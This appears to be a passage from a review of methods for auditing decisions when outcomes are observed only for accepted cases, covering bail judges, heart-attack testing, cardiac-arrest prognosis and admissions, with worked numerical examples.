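The researchers examined 25,918 felony arrests in a large US county. They started with a model that predicted rearrest from age and past arrests, then added whether the arrest took place in a heavily policed area. Since they could not observe true offending, they simulated it under a range of assumptions. Adding the location made predictions of crime worse if people arrested in heavily policed areas were less likely to reoffend than others of the same age with the same number of arrests, and better if they were sufficiently more likely to reoffend. The arrest records cannot show which of these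 is true.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues had better evidence from health care, where some hospitals use predicted spending to choose patients for extra help. White patients tend to cost more than equally sick Black patients because they have better access to treatment. The researchers trained two models to predict spending, using synthetic data that closely imitated real patient records. One model used 150 facts about each patient, and the other used 128, leaving out demographics and past spending. Whatever the size of the programme, the smaller model selected more Black patients and more patients who had at least three chronic diseases the following year. Chronic disease is also an imperfect measure of need, since a doctor has to diagnose it before it appears in the records.

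Using a proxy is a separate problem from selective labels because it distorts the recorded outcomes of accepted cases too. If a court released everyone, an auditor would learn how many people the police rearrested but still not how many committed crimes. Guerdan, Coston and colleagues (2023) found that existing corrections for proxies become much less reliable when decisions also affect the outcomes, and developed a method that handles both problems. Missed hearings are less vulnerable to label bias than arrests because the court observes absences directly, although a defendant who forgot the date counts the same as one who fled.

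### A judge with accurate beliefs and unknown aims

Even with the right outcome, an auditor still has to separate mistakes from private information and unusual aims. Rambachan (2022), in *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, does this by describing a judge who makes no mistakes and asking whether any such judge could have made the recorded decisions. The description has four premises:

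1. The judge sees the recorded characteristics, X, and some private information, Z. The auditor assumes nothing about what Z contains, and it can differ from judge to judge.
2. The judge's beliefs are accurate. Among defendants whom the judge gives a 30% chance of failing to appear, 30% would do so.
3. The judge wants to avoid both releasing people who fail to appear and jailing people who would have appeared. The relative importance of these errors can depend on some of the recorded characteristics.
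4. The judge makes whichever choice has the lower expected cost, and may choose either if the costs are equal.

Let p be the judge's estimate of a defendant's risk, a the cost of a mistaken acceptance and b the cost of a mistaken rejection. Releasing the defendant has an expected cost of p × a, and jailing them has an expected cost of (1 − p) × b. Release is therefore the better choice when p is below the threshold

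t = b / (a + b)

A judge who considers a mistaken rejection half as bad as a mistaken acceptance should release anyone whose risk is below one third. The auditor doesn't know a, b or p. By Rambachan's definition, a judge makes systematic prediction mistakes if no combination of permitted costs and private information could make the judge's decisions fit the four premises.

Rambachan's approach gives judges a great deal of benefit of the doubt because it doesn't assume a particular form for their private information, which could be a hunch, a letter from an employer or perfect knowledge of the future. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull, in their model of New York judges, and Chan, Gentzkow and Yu, in their model of radiologists, instead assume that private information is a signal with bell-shaped noise.

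### Why any decisions can be justified

With so much freedom, the auditor can never find a mistake. Rambachan proves that the premises fit any pattern of decisions in two situations.

The first is when every recorded characteristic may affect the judge's aims. Suppose a judge releases many people who have often missed court and jails many who never have. An auditor can explain this by supposing that the judge considers it terrible to jail the first kind of person unnecessarily and hardly minds jailing the second kind. Each kind of record has its own threshold, so no comparison between them can reveal a mistake. (The explanation also requires that jailed defendants could be at least as risky as released defendants with the same record, which most auditors would allow.)

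If instead the missing outcomes may take any value, everyone in jail might have failed to appear if released. In that case, a judge with perfect private information would have been right to jail them all, even those who looked safe in the recorded data.

To find mistakes, an auditor therefore has to make one assumption about the judge's aims and another about the missing outcomes. The assumption about aims has to cover more than which outcome the judge cares about, because a judge who cares only about missed hearings might still be more reluctant to jail some people than others.

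The assumption about aims is an exclusion restriction, which limits the characteristics that may affect the judge's aims. An auditor might allow the aims to depend on the defendant's race and age and the seriousness of the charge, and assume that everything else in the record matters only because it helps to predict risk. The judge could then be prejudiced, or especially lenient with the young, without counting as mistaken. Rambachan suggests choosing the characteristics by following earlier studies, asking which ones the law allows a judge to care about, or trying several lists and comparing the results.

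The assumption about missing outcomes sets an upper bound on the risk of detained defendants. In New York, Rambachan relied on quasi-random assignment and used the records of more lenient judges to bound how many of a strict judge's detained defendants could have failed to appear if released. This method doesn't require monotonicity.

### Testing for misranking

With these two assumptions, a mistake becomes a form of misranking that an auditor can detect. Take defendants who are alike in every characteristic that may affect the judge's aims, so that the same threshold t applies to all of them. The judge releases people only if their predicted risk is at most t. Because the predictions are accurate, the failure rate in any released group must also be at most t. By the same reasoning, the failure rate that any detained group would have had must be at least t. So for every released group and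 every detained group,

failure rate of the released group ≤ t ≤ highest possible failure rate of the detained group

If any released group's failure rate exceeds the upper bound for a detained group, no value of t can satisfy both conditions. Rambachan also proves the converse, that if no released group's failure rate exceeds the upper bound for any detained group, some threshold and some private information would justify all the decisions.

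Suppose a judge hears the cases of 200 defendants of the same race and age who face similar charges. Half have often missed court dates and half never have.

| | Often missed court | Never missed court |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants | 100 | 100 |
| Released | 50 | 80 |
| Released and failed to appear | 25 (50%) | 8 (10%) |
| Detained | 50 | 20 |

The judge has released people with a 50% failure rate, so t must be at least 50%. To find an upper bound on the failure rate of the 20 detained defendants who had never missed court, the auditor looks at more lenient judges. Those judges released 95 of 100 similar defendants, and 10 of the 95 failed to appear. Even if the other 5 would all have failed, no more than 15 in 100 defendants of this kind would miss court. The first judge's released defendants account for 8 of those 15, which leaves at most 7 among the 20 in jail, or 35%. Because the judge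 jailed people whose average risk is at most 35%, t can't be above 35%. This contradicts the lower bound of 50%, so the judge fails the test.

Swapping defendants shows the mistake. If the court jailed 10 of the released people who had often missed court, chosen at random, it would prevent 5 missed hearings on average. If it then released 10 of the jailed people who had never missed court, it would add at most 3.5. The jail would hold the same number of people, and defendants would miss at least 1.5 fewer hearings on average. The judge should prefer this result however serious one error is relative to the other, provided each error is equally serious for both kinds of defendant.

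The result depends on having informative records from lenient judges. Suppose they had instead released 85 of the 100 defendants who had never missed court, and 9 had failed to appear. Then up to 24 in 100 could be people who would miss court if released, including up to 16 of the 20 in jail, or 80%. The judge would pass, but this would mean only that the auditor cannot rule out accurate prediction.

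### New York's busiest judges

Rambachan applied the test to New York bail decisions from 2008 to 2013, using 569,256 cases with white or Black defendants. He tested the 25 judges with the most cases, each of whom had heard at least 5,000. Kleinberg and colleagues had mostly pooled judges. Rambachan argues that pooling requires assuming that all judges have the same aims and equally good private information. Testing each judge separately avoids this assumption.

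Even 5,000 cases are too few to compare every kind of record. Reducing each characteristic to two values still left 134,062 combinations, with about four cases each in the whole sample. Rambachan therefore used other judges' cases to train a model that predicted missed hearings, and sorted defendants into ten groups by predicted risk. He then checked whether released defendants in the five riskier groups missed hearings more often than detained defendants in the five safer groups possibly could have if released. Merging defendants in this way can hide a mistake but can't falsely indicate one, because the average of rates below a threshold is also below it.

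*Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data*, Rambachan and Ludwig's (2024) report for the University of Chicago Crime Lab, gives the same main results. The table shows how many of the 25 judges failed under different exclusion restrictions. The last column corrects for the number of judges tested, so that the chance of wrongly failing even one is at most 5%.

| What may affect the judge's aims | Judges who failed | Judges who failed after correction |
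|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the record | 12 (48%) | 6 (24%) |
| Race | 12 (48%) | 6 (24%) |
| Race and age | 12 (48%) | 5 (20%) |
| Race and whether the charge is a felony | 14 (56%) | 8 (32%) |

The finding that at least 20% of judges make systematic mistakes therefore refers to 5 of the 25 busiest judges. Those 25 heard about 43% of the cases but were fewer than a tenth of the 265 judges in the data. The journal version, Rambachan (2024), also reports at least 20%, but its abstract refers to the risk of misconduct, not specifically to missed hearings.

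More judges failed when the test allowed the felony charge to affect their aims. Yet if none of the aims in this wider range can explain a judge's decisions, none in a narrower range can either. The differences between rows must therefore come partly from how well each version of the test detects mistakes, because each version sorts defendants into different groups.

Changing the outcome affects the results more. At least 64% of the judges failed the test when Rambachan and Ludwig counted both missed hearings and new arrests as misconduct, compared with at least 20% when they treated missed hearings, violent crimes and other crimes as separate outcomes. Separating the outcomes partly addresses omitted payoff bias. But the test in Rambachan's 2022 draft adds up the risks of the separate outcomes with equal weight, so a judge who cared far more about violence than about missed hearings could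 fail it without making any mistake.

### Underreacting to very high and very low risk

The test can also indicate how a judge's beliefs are wrong. In the example of the 200 defendants, the judge acts as if the threshold were at least 50% for people who had often missed court and at most 35% for people who never had. If the judge really applies the same threshold to both groups, the judge must be underestimating the risk of the first group, overestimating the risk of the second, or both.

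Rambachan measures this by comparing odds. Suppose the true risks of failing to appear are 20% in one group and 80% in another, but a judge believes they are 33% and 67%. The true odds are 16 times as high in the second group as in the first, but the judge thinks they are 4 times as high, so the perceived ratio is a quarter of the true one. For the judge with 200 defendants, the same calculation uses the two apparent thresholds. The odds are 1 to 1 at 50% and 7 to 13 at 35%, so the perceived ratio is at most 54% of the true one.

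For New York judges who failed the test, Rambachan compared the tenth of defendants with the highest predicted risk and the tenth with the lowest. Wherever the data were informative, the perceived ratio between the two groups was smaller than the true one, so these judges acted as if very risky and very safe defendants were more alike than they were. He suggests that the judges may have given too little attention to the recorded facts, but the test does not show the cause.

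For every judge who failed before the correction, the largest misranking involved the two riskiest or two safest of the ten groups. When Rambachan and Ludwig tested only the middle six groups, every judge passed. But the test is better at detecting mistakes at the extremes, where the true differences in risk are largest. A judge who confused two middle groups with risks of 15% and 20% would probably pass, because the bounds are too wide to reveal such a small error.

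Rambachan and Ludwig also estimated how common the mistakes were by finding the smallest share of a judge's cases that an auditor would have to set aside for the rest to be consistent with accurate prediction. When race and age were allowed to affect judges' aims, the median share among judges who failed before the correction was 31%, and the range was 6% to 42%. The calculation treats everyone in the same risk group alike, so the median judge was not necessarily wrong about 31% of individual defendants.

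### Replacing some decisions or all of them

A court that found such mistakes might want to let an algorithm make some of the decisions. In the 2022 draft, Rambachan compared the judges with an algorithm by adding up the harm from missed hearings and from unnecessary detention. Because nobody knows how many detained defendants would have appeared in court, he calculated worst-case welfare for both, meaning the lowest welfare consistent with the data. He repeated this under different assumptions about how harmful unnecessary detention is.

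When the algorithm replaced the failing judges only for the two riskiest and two safest groups, worst-case welfare was never lower than under the judges' own decisions, and it was up to 20% higher under some views of how harmful detention is. The journal version also reports that replacing judges where they make systematic mistakes improves on current practice.

Replacing judges with the algorithm in every case raised worst-case welfare for most views about how bad detention is. But if an unnecessary detention was between 30% and 80% as bad as a missed hearing, full replacement either failed to improve worst-case welfare or lowered it, by up to 25% for some values. At those values, the algorithm's release rate was closest to the judges'. Rambachan suggests that the judges' aims there may have been close to the policymaker's, so the algorithm had little to correct, while the judges' private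 information about defendants in the middle groups was useful. Replacing judges who had passed the test could also lower worst-case welfare.

This is less favourable to full replacement than the re-ranking exercise by Kleinberg and colleagues, in which more than half of the reduction in missed hearings remained under an extreme assumption about the people in jail. But the two exercises differ in what they test. Kleinberg and colleagues kept the release rate fixed and used a detailed risk score, while Rambachan's algorithm also set the release rate and could distinguish only ten levels of risk among defendants of the same race and age group.

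A higher worst case also does not guarantee a better result. The judge's worst case and the algorithm's may come from different sets of missing outcomes, and only one set can be true. If the judge's policy could score anywhere from 40 to 80 and the algorithm's from 50 to 60, the algorithm has the better worst case, but the judge might still do better. The evidence for replacing decisions at the extremes is stronger because it also rests on the misrankings, which show that some swaps would help whatever the missing outcomes are.

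All of these figures assume that the algorithm's recommendation is final, but Rambachan and Ludwig expect that judges will still make the final decision in practice. They also note that New York changed its bail law substantially in 2019, so the results may not describe its judges today.

### What a failed test means

The test is of a joint hypothesis, as Rambachan and Ludwig describe it, so a judge who fails has violated at least one of several assumptions. For example, the judge may predict inaccurately, or may have aims that depend on a factor the exclusion restriction rules out.

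Private information causes a particular difficulty because the model lets it affect the judge's predictions in any way, but not the judge's aims. Suppose the judge with 200 defendants accepts a risk of up to 55% from people caring for young children and 30% from everyone else. The 50 people released despite often missing court are all carers, with a risk of 50%. The 20 jailed despite never missing court are not carers, and their risk is 35%. The judge predicts every risk accurately and makes every decision according to those aims, but still fails the test. The New York data did not include family circumstances, so the auditor could not compare carers only with other carers.

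An unrecorded aim could explain the New York results only if it favoured people who were more likely to miss court, because the failing judges released too many high-risk people and jailed too many low-risk people. A judge who disliked repeat offenders would tend to do the opposite. Sympathy for defendants who were ill or homeless could produce this pattern if those defendants were more likely to miss hearings. Allowing for race, age and the seriousness of the charge makes some other explanations less likely, but does not rule this one out.

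The upper bounds could also be wrong if some judges received riskier defendants than others. Rambachan found that recorded characteristics were generally balanced across strict and lenient judges, except for a small but statistically detectable imbalance among young Black defendants. This imbalance deserves attention because most of the largest misrankings involved Black defendants.

Bail is another possible explanation, especially for the low-risk people in jail, whom a judge may have expected to pay and go home. The earlier check on people released without bail does not rule this out, because it covers risky people who went free. Rambachan therefore extended the test to judges who must predict both whether defendants can pay and whether they will come to court, and at least 32% of the 25 judges failed it. Some low-risk defendants may have stayed in jail because a judge overestimated what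 they could afford. That would also be a prediction mistake, but a better forecast of missed hearings would not correct it.

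## Following up patients who were not tested or treated

When a doctor decides against a test, the patient's disease may still be discovered later. For example, some patients whom a radiologist had cleared came back with pneumonia. Follow-up can therefore give an auditor some information about rejected patients, although a later illness is not the same as the result the test would have given. Follow-up can't help when the decision itself prevents the outcome, as when doctors withdraw life support.

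### Verification bias

Researchers measure the accuracy of a cheap test by comparing its results with those of a reference test, such as a biopsy, that settles whether the patient has the disease. But doctors mostly order the reference test for patients whose cheap test was positive. *Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* gives the example of PSA, a blood test for prostate cancer. Doctors usually recommend a biopsy only if the PSA level is above a threshold, so little is known about how many men below it have cancer.

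The resulting error, called verification bias, affects both standard measures of accuracy. If researchers use only patients who had the reference test, they usually overestimate sensitivity (the share of ill people who test positive) and underestimate specificity (the share of healthy people who test negative). *Bayesian Methods for Medical Test Accuracy* cites reviews that found the bias in 31 of 33 studies of tests for coronary artery disease and in 54% of 112 studies in major medical journals.

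Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published a correction in 1983. *Adjusting for verification bias in diagnostic accuracy measures* explains that the correction takes the proportion of patients with the disease among those who had the reference test and applies it to those who did not. Suppose 1,000 men take a blood test, and doctors then biopsy 160 of the 200 who test positive and 80 of the 800 who test negative.

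| | Positive blood test | Negative blood test |
|---|---|---|
| All men | 200 | 800 |
| Men who had a biopsy | 160 | 80 |
| Biopsies that found cancer | 80 (50%) | 4 (5%) |
| Biopsies that found no cancer | 80 | 76 |
| Estimated men with cancer, after correction | 100 | 40 |
| Estimated men without cancer, after correction | 100 | 760 |

Among the men who had a biopsy, sensitivity is 95% (80 of 84) and specificity is 49% (76 of 156). Applying the 50% and 5% cancer rates to all the men, as in the last two rows, gives a sensitivity of 71% (100 of 140) and a specificity of 88% (760 of 860).

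The correction assumes that men with the same blood test result are equally likely to have cancer whether or not they had a biopsy. This is selection on observables, with the test result as the only recorded characteristic. The assumption would fail if doctors ordered biopsies after a negative test mainly for men with worrying symptoms. If only 1% of the 720 men with a negative test and no biopsy had cancer, the blood test would have missed about 11 cancers instead of 40, and its sensitivity would be 90%.

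The estimate of 40 missed cancers is also imprecise because it comes from only four men. The corrected sensitivity would be 83% if the biopsies had found two cancers among the men with negative tests, and 63% if they had found six. The PSA paper found in simulations that the corrections are inadequate when there are few missed cases.

*Statistical methods for evaluating the fine needle aspiration cytology procedure* applied the correction to a needle test for breast cancer, and the estimated sensitivity fell from 97% to 86%.

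Researchers can also follow up the patients who did not have the reference test. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* describes a study of lung scans for blood clots, in which 131 patients had normal or nearly normal scans. Only 57 had the reference test, and the researchers judged the other 74 by whether signs of a clot appeared later. Using a weaker standard for negative results can make sensitivity and specificity look too high. For instance, a patient whose clot dissolved unnoticed would be counted as a correct negative.

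Some prediction models are trained on data that label untested patients as healthy. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* shows why this is a problem when doctors test some groups less than others. If 20% of men and 20% of women have a disease, but doctors test half of the men and a quarter of the women at random, the records will show it in 10% of men and 5% of women. A model trained on those records would recommend fewer tests for women, which would preserve the gap in testing.

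### Tests for heart attack that found little

*Diagnosing Physician Error* (Mullainathan and Obermeyer, 2019) used follow-up to study how emergency doctors decide whom to test for a new blockage in the heart's arteries. Doctors can order a stress test, which monitors the heart while it works harder than usual, or go straight to catheterisation, which can confirm a blockage and open it with a stent in the same procedure. A stress test costs about $4,000 and catheterisation about $28,000.

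The data covered 246,265 visits to the emergency department of a large, highly ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. The researchers excluded patients who were 80 or older or already very ill, since treatment might not help them. Doctors tested patients in 2.9% of visits. The researchers counted a test as positive if the patient received a stent or bypass surgery within ten days, which happened for 14.6% of tested patients.

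They trained a model on three quarters of the patients to predict whether a test would be positive, and checked it on the rest. The model combined boosted decision trees with a regression method that keeps only the most useful variables, and used 16,405 facts available when the patient arrived. The table divides patients into five risk groups, each containing a fifth of the tested patients.

| Predicted risk | Positive tests | Cost per year of life gained | Share of all patients tested |
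|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 1.1% | $1,352,466 | 1.2% |
| Second | 3.6% | $318,603 | 1.7% |
| Third | 7.0% | $192,482 | 4.7% |
| Fourth | 16.8% | $114,146 | 8.8% |
| Highest | 42.9% | $46,017 | 38.3% |

On average, testing cost $89,714 per year of life gained, which is below the commonly used limit of $150,000. But 62.4% of tests were for patients whose predicted risk was so low that testing them cost more than that limit. Doctors' private information can't explain this, because these patients were tested and the test rarely led to treatment. The exact share depends on how much treatment helps. The researchers assumed, based on clinical trials, that a stent reduces the harm from a blockage by 25%, and they gave no value to the reassurance of a negative result.

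### Judging the decision not to test

More than 60% of patients in the highest-risk group went untested. If the model's predictions are used to fill in their missing results, doctors appear to have missed far more blockages than they found. In the quarter of the data used for checking, testing the untested high-risk patients would supposedly have produced 2,738 positive results, about ten times the 266 that doctors found.

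The researchers considered this implausible and showed that private information was partly responsible. The main model did not use electrocardiograms (ECGs), which doctors could see for some patients. Adding ECGs to the model lowered predicted risk for 97.5% of the patients who had one, including all the untested patients in the highest-risk group.

They therefore looked at what happened to untested patients over the next 30 days. They counted deaths, cardiac arrests, dangerous heart rhythms, and heart attack diagnoses confirmed by a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. To avoid counting problems doctors already knew about, they left out untested patients who had shown signs of heart damage during the visit.

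Only 1.1% of untested patients had one of these events. Under clinical guidelines for heart attack testing, rates up to 2% are acceptable, so there was no case for testing everyone. But the rate was 8.26% among untested patients whose predicted risk would have placed them in the top fifth of tested patients. These patients accounted for 0.9% of untested visits, or roughly 500 visits and a little over 40 events in the data used for checking.

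Doctors may have recognised the danger but decided that a patient was too frail for treatment. To check this, the researchers looked at patients who had not even received an ECG or a troponin test, cheap tests that doctors order at the slightest suspicion of heart trouble. In the highest-risk quarter, the event rate was 4.3% among untested patients without an ECG and 6.6% among those without a troponin test, compared with 7.5% among all untested patients. The lower rates suggest that doctors have useful private information, but both are well above 2%.

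### Why later events are an imperfect label

In Mullainathan and Obermeyer's model, the event rate among untested patients is

event rate = μ + ζ × b

Here b is the share of patients with a blockage, μ is the chance of an event from other causes, and ζ is the extra chance of an event from an untreated blockage. The auditor observes only the event rate. A rate of 8% could mean that 20% of patients had a blockage, if μ is 1% and ζ is 35%, or that only 5% did, if μ is 5% and ζ is 60%.

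The researchers use the 2% guideline, which already allows for events from other causes, so they don't have to estimate μ and ζ. But a single threshold treats μ as the same for everyone, and older people are more likely to die within a month for reasons unrelated to a blockage. The high-risk untested patients had an average age of 58.5, compared with 42 for all untested patients. This objection applies less to the confirmed heart problems than to the deaths. In the highest-risk quarter, 4.9% of untested patients had a diagnosed heart problem and 3.3% died. However, even a confirmed heart attack could have begun after the visit.

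Other errors make the event rate too low. *Appendix to: Diagnosing Physician Error* (2021) explains that many blockages cause no event within 30 days, and that some harm, such as heart failure, can appear years later. The study's data also included non-fatal events only if patients returned to the same group of hospitals, and an unaffiliated hospital was two blocks away.

The appendix also compares the guideline's 2% threshold with one based on the cost of testing. Untested patients whose predicted risk was just high enough to justify a test at $150,000 per year of life had an event rate of about 3.2%. By that standard, the guideline's threshold is slightly too low, but the highest-risk patients exceed both thresholds.

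### Comparing shifts that test more and less

High event rates show that some untested patients were in danger, but not that a test would have helped them. For more direct evidence, Mullainathan and Obermeyer compared patients who arrived during different shifts. The nurses and other staff who first assess patients can influence whether a doctor orders a test, for example by mentioning that someone with chest pain was sweating. These staff change from shift to shift, so a patient's arrival time quasi-randomly determines who assesses them.

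For each patient on 3,951 shifts, the researchers measured how often staff tested the other patients on the same shift, and adjusted for the hour, day of the week, time of year and predicted risk. Patients on high-testing and low-testing shifts had similar recorded characteristics. Across 123,289 first visits, patients who arrived on high-testing shifts were no healthier on average over the following year than those who arrived on low-testing shifts.

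High-risk patients benefited from testing. In the top risk group, the estimates imply that mortality within a year was 2.6 percentage points, or about a third, lower on shifts with the highest testing rates than on those with the lowest. This addresses the objection about frail patients, because testing would not have reduced mortality if doctors had been right that treatment couldn't help them.

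But the size of the effect is hard to believe. At a predicted risk of 32%, about the average for untested patients in the top group, the regressions imply roughly 20 fewer deaths for every 100 extra tests, yet only 7.7% of the group died within the year. Even if the extra tests went to the patients in the greatest danger, the treatment that follows a positive test prevents only some deaths. The margin of error is wide enough that the true benefit could be much smaller.

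Another possibility is that staff who test more also help patients in other ways, such as by monitoring them more closely. The researchers reply that better general care should have helped low-risk patients too, but those patients did not benefit. That argument is weaker if the other help, like testing, mainly benefited people with heart problems.

Estimates of how many more tests doctors should do range from 15.6% to 99.5% of the current number. For the low estimate, the researchers assumed that only the highest-risk group benefits, and that every shift would test this group as often as the highest-testing quarter of shifts did. For the high estimate, they assumed that untested patients would benefit as much as tested patients with the same predicted risk. This assumption, called selection on observables, is contradicted by the ECG results.

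The low estimate has a problem too. An average shift had 62 patients and fewer than two tests, so some shifts probably ranked in the top quarter for testing because they happened to receive more patients who needed a test. Other shifts could not match those shifts' testing rate without testing people who needed it less.

Low-testing shifts also tested fewer patients at every level of risk, so a hospital that paid doctors to test less could lose valuable tests along with wasteful ones. The researchers found similar over-testing and under-testing in more than 4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients across the United States. They could not repeat their strongest checks there because those records had no ECGs, troponin results or shift times.

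### Diseases that an electrocardiogram cannot show

Follow-up can also show that a prediction model has learned the wrong thing. Schubert and colleagues, whose ECG models ranked untested patients backwards, worked out when this happens. They studied acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions in which blood flow to the heart suddenly falls. Some of these conditions leave clear marks on an ECG, and others may leave none. The researchers call a prediction target recoverable if the model's input contains information about it.

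Suppose that 10% of patients, both those with normal ECGs and those with abnormal ones, have a form of the disease that an ECG cannot show. Another 30% of patients with abnormal ECGs have a form that it can show. Doctors test 90% of patients with abnormal ECGs. Among patients with normal ECGs, they test 90% of those with the invisible form, who have worrying symptoms, and 5% of the others.

| | Normal ECG | Abnormal ECG |
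|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Ill | 100 (10%) | 400 (40%) |
| Tested | 135 | 900 |
| Ill among the tested | 90 (67%) | 360 (40%) |
| Untested | 865 | 100 |
| Ill among the untested | 10 (1%) | 40 (40%) |

A model trained on the tested patients learns that a normal ECG means a 67% risk and an abnormal one a 40% risk. Among untested patients, the risks are 1% and 40%. The model has correctly learned the pattern among tested patients, but doctors created that pattern by choosing whom to test.

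Reweighting by the recorded data can't correct this. It would give more weight to each tested patient with a normal ECG, but 67% of them would still be ill. In the researchers' simulation, this kind of reweighting left the AUC among untested patients at 0.378. Weights that also used the clinical signs doctors had acted on raised it to 0.638, but a real auditor would rarely have data on all of those signs. Training the model to predict only the visible form of the disease also gave 0.638.

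The model's ranking reverses only when some disease is invisible and testing is selective. When doctors in the simulation tested patients as selectively as possible, the model did worse than guessing once invisible disease made up about 35% to 40% of cases. When they tested at random, invisible disease made the model less informative but did not reverse its ranking.

To see whether this happens with real diseases, the researchers trained separate models on 13,589 patients in Chongqing, China, who had all had an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. They then applied the models to untested patients in the American emergency department. One model predicted complete blockages, which often show on an ECG. The rate of events within 30 days rose from 2.7% in the tenth of patients with the lowest scores to 30.5% in the tenth with the highest. Another model predicted unstable angina, which can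 occur with a normal ECG. With that model, the rate fell from 34.3% in the lowest-scoring tenth to 5.7% in the highest.

A model trained on all forms of acute coronary syndrome combined was close to useless, with an AUC of 0.517. About 70% of its training cases were unstable angina. Patients with very high or very low scores had more events than those with scores in the middle.

Later events have the same weaknesses here as in the study of emergency doctors. An abnormal ECG can be a sign of other illnesses that kill within a month, so a model that predicts events among untested patients isn't necessarily finding missed blockages. Choosing a target that can be seen on an ECG also doesn't help patients whose disease doesn't show up there. Finding them requires other information, such as symptoms and blood tests.

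### Self-fulfilling prognosis after cardiac arrest

Many patients whose hearts have been restarted after a cardiac arrest remain in a coma. If doctors believe that a patient will not regain consciousness, they may withdraw life support with the family's agreement. The patient then dies, which seems to confirm the prognosis even if it was wrong, a problem called a self-fulfilling prognosis. Here, patients are accepted if treatment continues and rejected if it stops, and follow-up cannot show how a rejected patient would have done if treatment had continued.

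The problem is easy to overlook because the records show a death rather than a missing outcome. A model trained to count every death as a failure to recover will partly predict which patients doctors will withdraw treatment from. Similarly, a model trained on records that count untested patients as healthy will partly predict which patients doctors will test.

*Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) covers 2,497 patients treated at one American hospital after a cardiac arrest between 2010 and 2022. The outcome was clear for 1,068 of them, of whom 726 regained consciousness and left hospital alive. For the other 1,429, nobody knows whether their brains would have recovered. Doctors had withdrawn life support from 867 of these patients, and the other 562 had suffered organ failure or another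 cardiac arrest.

Without assumptions about the uncertain patients, the share of all patients who could have recovered is between 29% and 86%. To learn more, the researchers used estimates from an earlier study, in which three to five experts read a summary of each uncertain case. Each expert chose one of seven ranges for the chance that the patient would have woken and left hospital alive if treatment had continued.

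All the experts put the chance of recovery at 1% or less for 518 patients and above 1% for 225. They disagreed about whether it was above 1% for the remaining 686, almost half of the total. If the experts were right about the 518 patients they considered nearly hopeless, the upper bound on the recovery rate would fall from 86% to 66%. Researchers can also use the estimates to identify patients for whom withdrawal may have been a mistake, which they could not do from the deaths alone.

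Shen and colleagues then compared models trained with the experts' estimates to models trained without them. A neural network trained only on patients with clear outcomes had an AUC of 0.882 on such patients. But for the uncertain patients, its predicted chances of recovery differed from the experts' average by 41 percentage points. Another version, trained to match the experts closely, reduced this difference to 5 points, and its AUC was almost the same at 0.884.

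The second model's predictions were much worse for patients with clear outcomes, because it gave nearly everyone a low chance of recovery. Its mean squared error rose from 0.116 to 0.407. Since 68% of these patients recovered, predicting a 68% chance for each of them would have given an error of about 0.22. A decision to withdraw life support depends on the probability itself, but the AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so it did not reveal the problem.

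Some conflict between the two goals is unavoidable if doctors have information that isn't in the records. Suppose 100 patients have identical records. The outcome is clear for 40, of whom 24 recovered, and experts estimate that the other 60 had an average 5% chance of recovery, equivalent to 3 recoveries. If the experts are right, the best prediction for a new patient with this record is 27%, the rate for the two groups combined. That is too low for the first group and too high for the second. The models used only nine basic facts, such as age and heart rhythm, so they could easily have missed signs that doctors saw at the bedside.

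The same conflict would appear if the experts were too pessimistic, and the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right. Experts learn from patients they have seen. If doctors nearly always withdraw life support when a certain sign is present, few experts will have seen such a patient recover, even if some could. When the experts agree, they may then be repeating the original prognosis instead of testing it. An auditor could check their estimates for patients who stayed on life support, but accurate estimates for those patients would not prove that the experts were right about patients whose life support was withdrawn.

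## Studies that observed applicants who would have been rejected

Researchers cannot observe how a rejected student or borrower would have done, so some have looked for cases where an institution accepted people it would normally reject. Such cases are rare, and most of the evidence on how well colleges and employers choose still comes from the people they accepted. Relying on that evidence can make a useful test look worthless.

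### Range restriction

Suppose a college's applicants average 500 on an entrance test, with a standard deviation of 100, and their scores would have a correlation of 0.5 with first-year grades if everyone enrolled. The college admits the top-scoring fifth. Among these students, the standard deviation of scores is only about 47, and the correlation between scores and grades is 0.26.

The test is as informative as before, since 100 extra points still predict the same improvement in grades. But the admitted students all have fairly similar scores, so most of the differences in their grades come from other things, such as effort or health. Psychologists call this range restriction. The classical correction for it is

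R = ru / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

Here r is the correlation among admitted students, and u is the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among those admitted. In the example, r is 0.26 and u is 100/47, so R is 0.50. For rejected applicants, the college needs only test scores, which it already has, and not grades.

The correction assumes that the straight line relating scores to grades also holds for rejected applicants, with the same scatter around it. That is reasonable if the college selects by test score alone. If it also holds interviews, a rejected applicant with a high score probably did badly in the interview, and may differ from admitted students with the same score in ways that affect grades. In *Validity Of Admissions Measures in Predicting Performance Outcomes*, Kulatunga-Moruzi and Norman argue that the low correlations in studies of admitted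 students are hard to interpret and don't show how rejected applicants would have done. They compared applicants McMaster University had accepted with applicants it had not accepted.

### Trading one strength against another

The psychologist Robyn Dawes described a worse problem in a 1975 *Science* article on graduate admissions. Colleges let applicants make up for a weakness in one area with a strength in another. Admitted students with poor test scores therefore tend to have other strengths, which can make the test look less useful than it is.

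Suppose 400 people apply to a graduate programme, 100 of each kind in the table. The percentages are the shares who would complete the degree if admitted.

| | Strong letters of recommendation | Weak letters of recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| High test score | 90% | 50% |
| Low test score | 70% | 30% |

A high score raises the chance of completion by 20 percentage points, whether the letters are strong or weak. The programme admits everyone with at least one strength, so it rejects only the 100 applicants in the bottom right corner. Of the 200 admitted students with high scores, 140 (70%) finish. Of the 100 with low scores, 70 (70%) finish, so the test seems not to predict completion among admitted students.

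A high score can even seem to predict failure. If 60 of the 100 applicants with both strengths choose a more famous university, 61% of the remaining students with high scores finish (86 of 140), compared with 70% of those with low scores. The correction for range restriction doesn't help in either case. It scales up the correlation among admitted students, so a correlation of zero stays at zero and a negative one becomes more negative.

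A programme that dropped the test because of this evidence would make worse choices. With the test, it admits 300 students, and 210 of them finish. If it filled the same 300 places by taking everyone with strong letters and a random half of the others, about 200 would finish.

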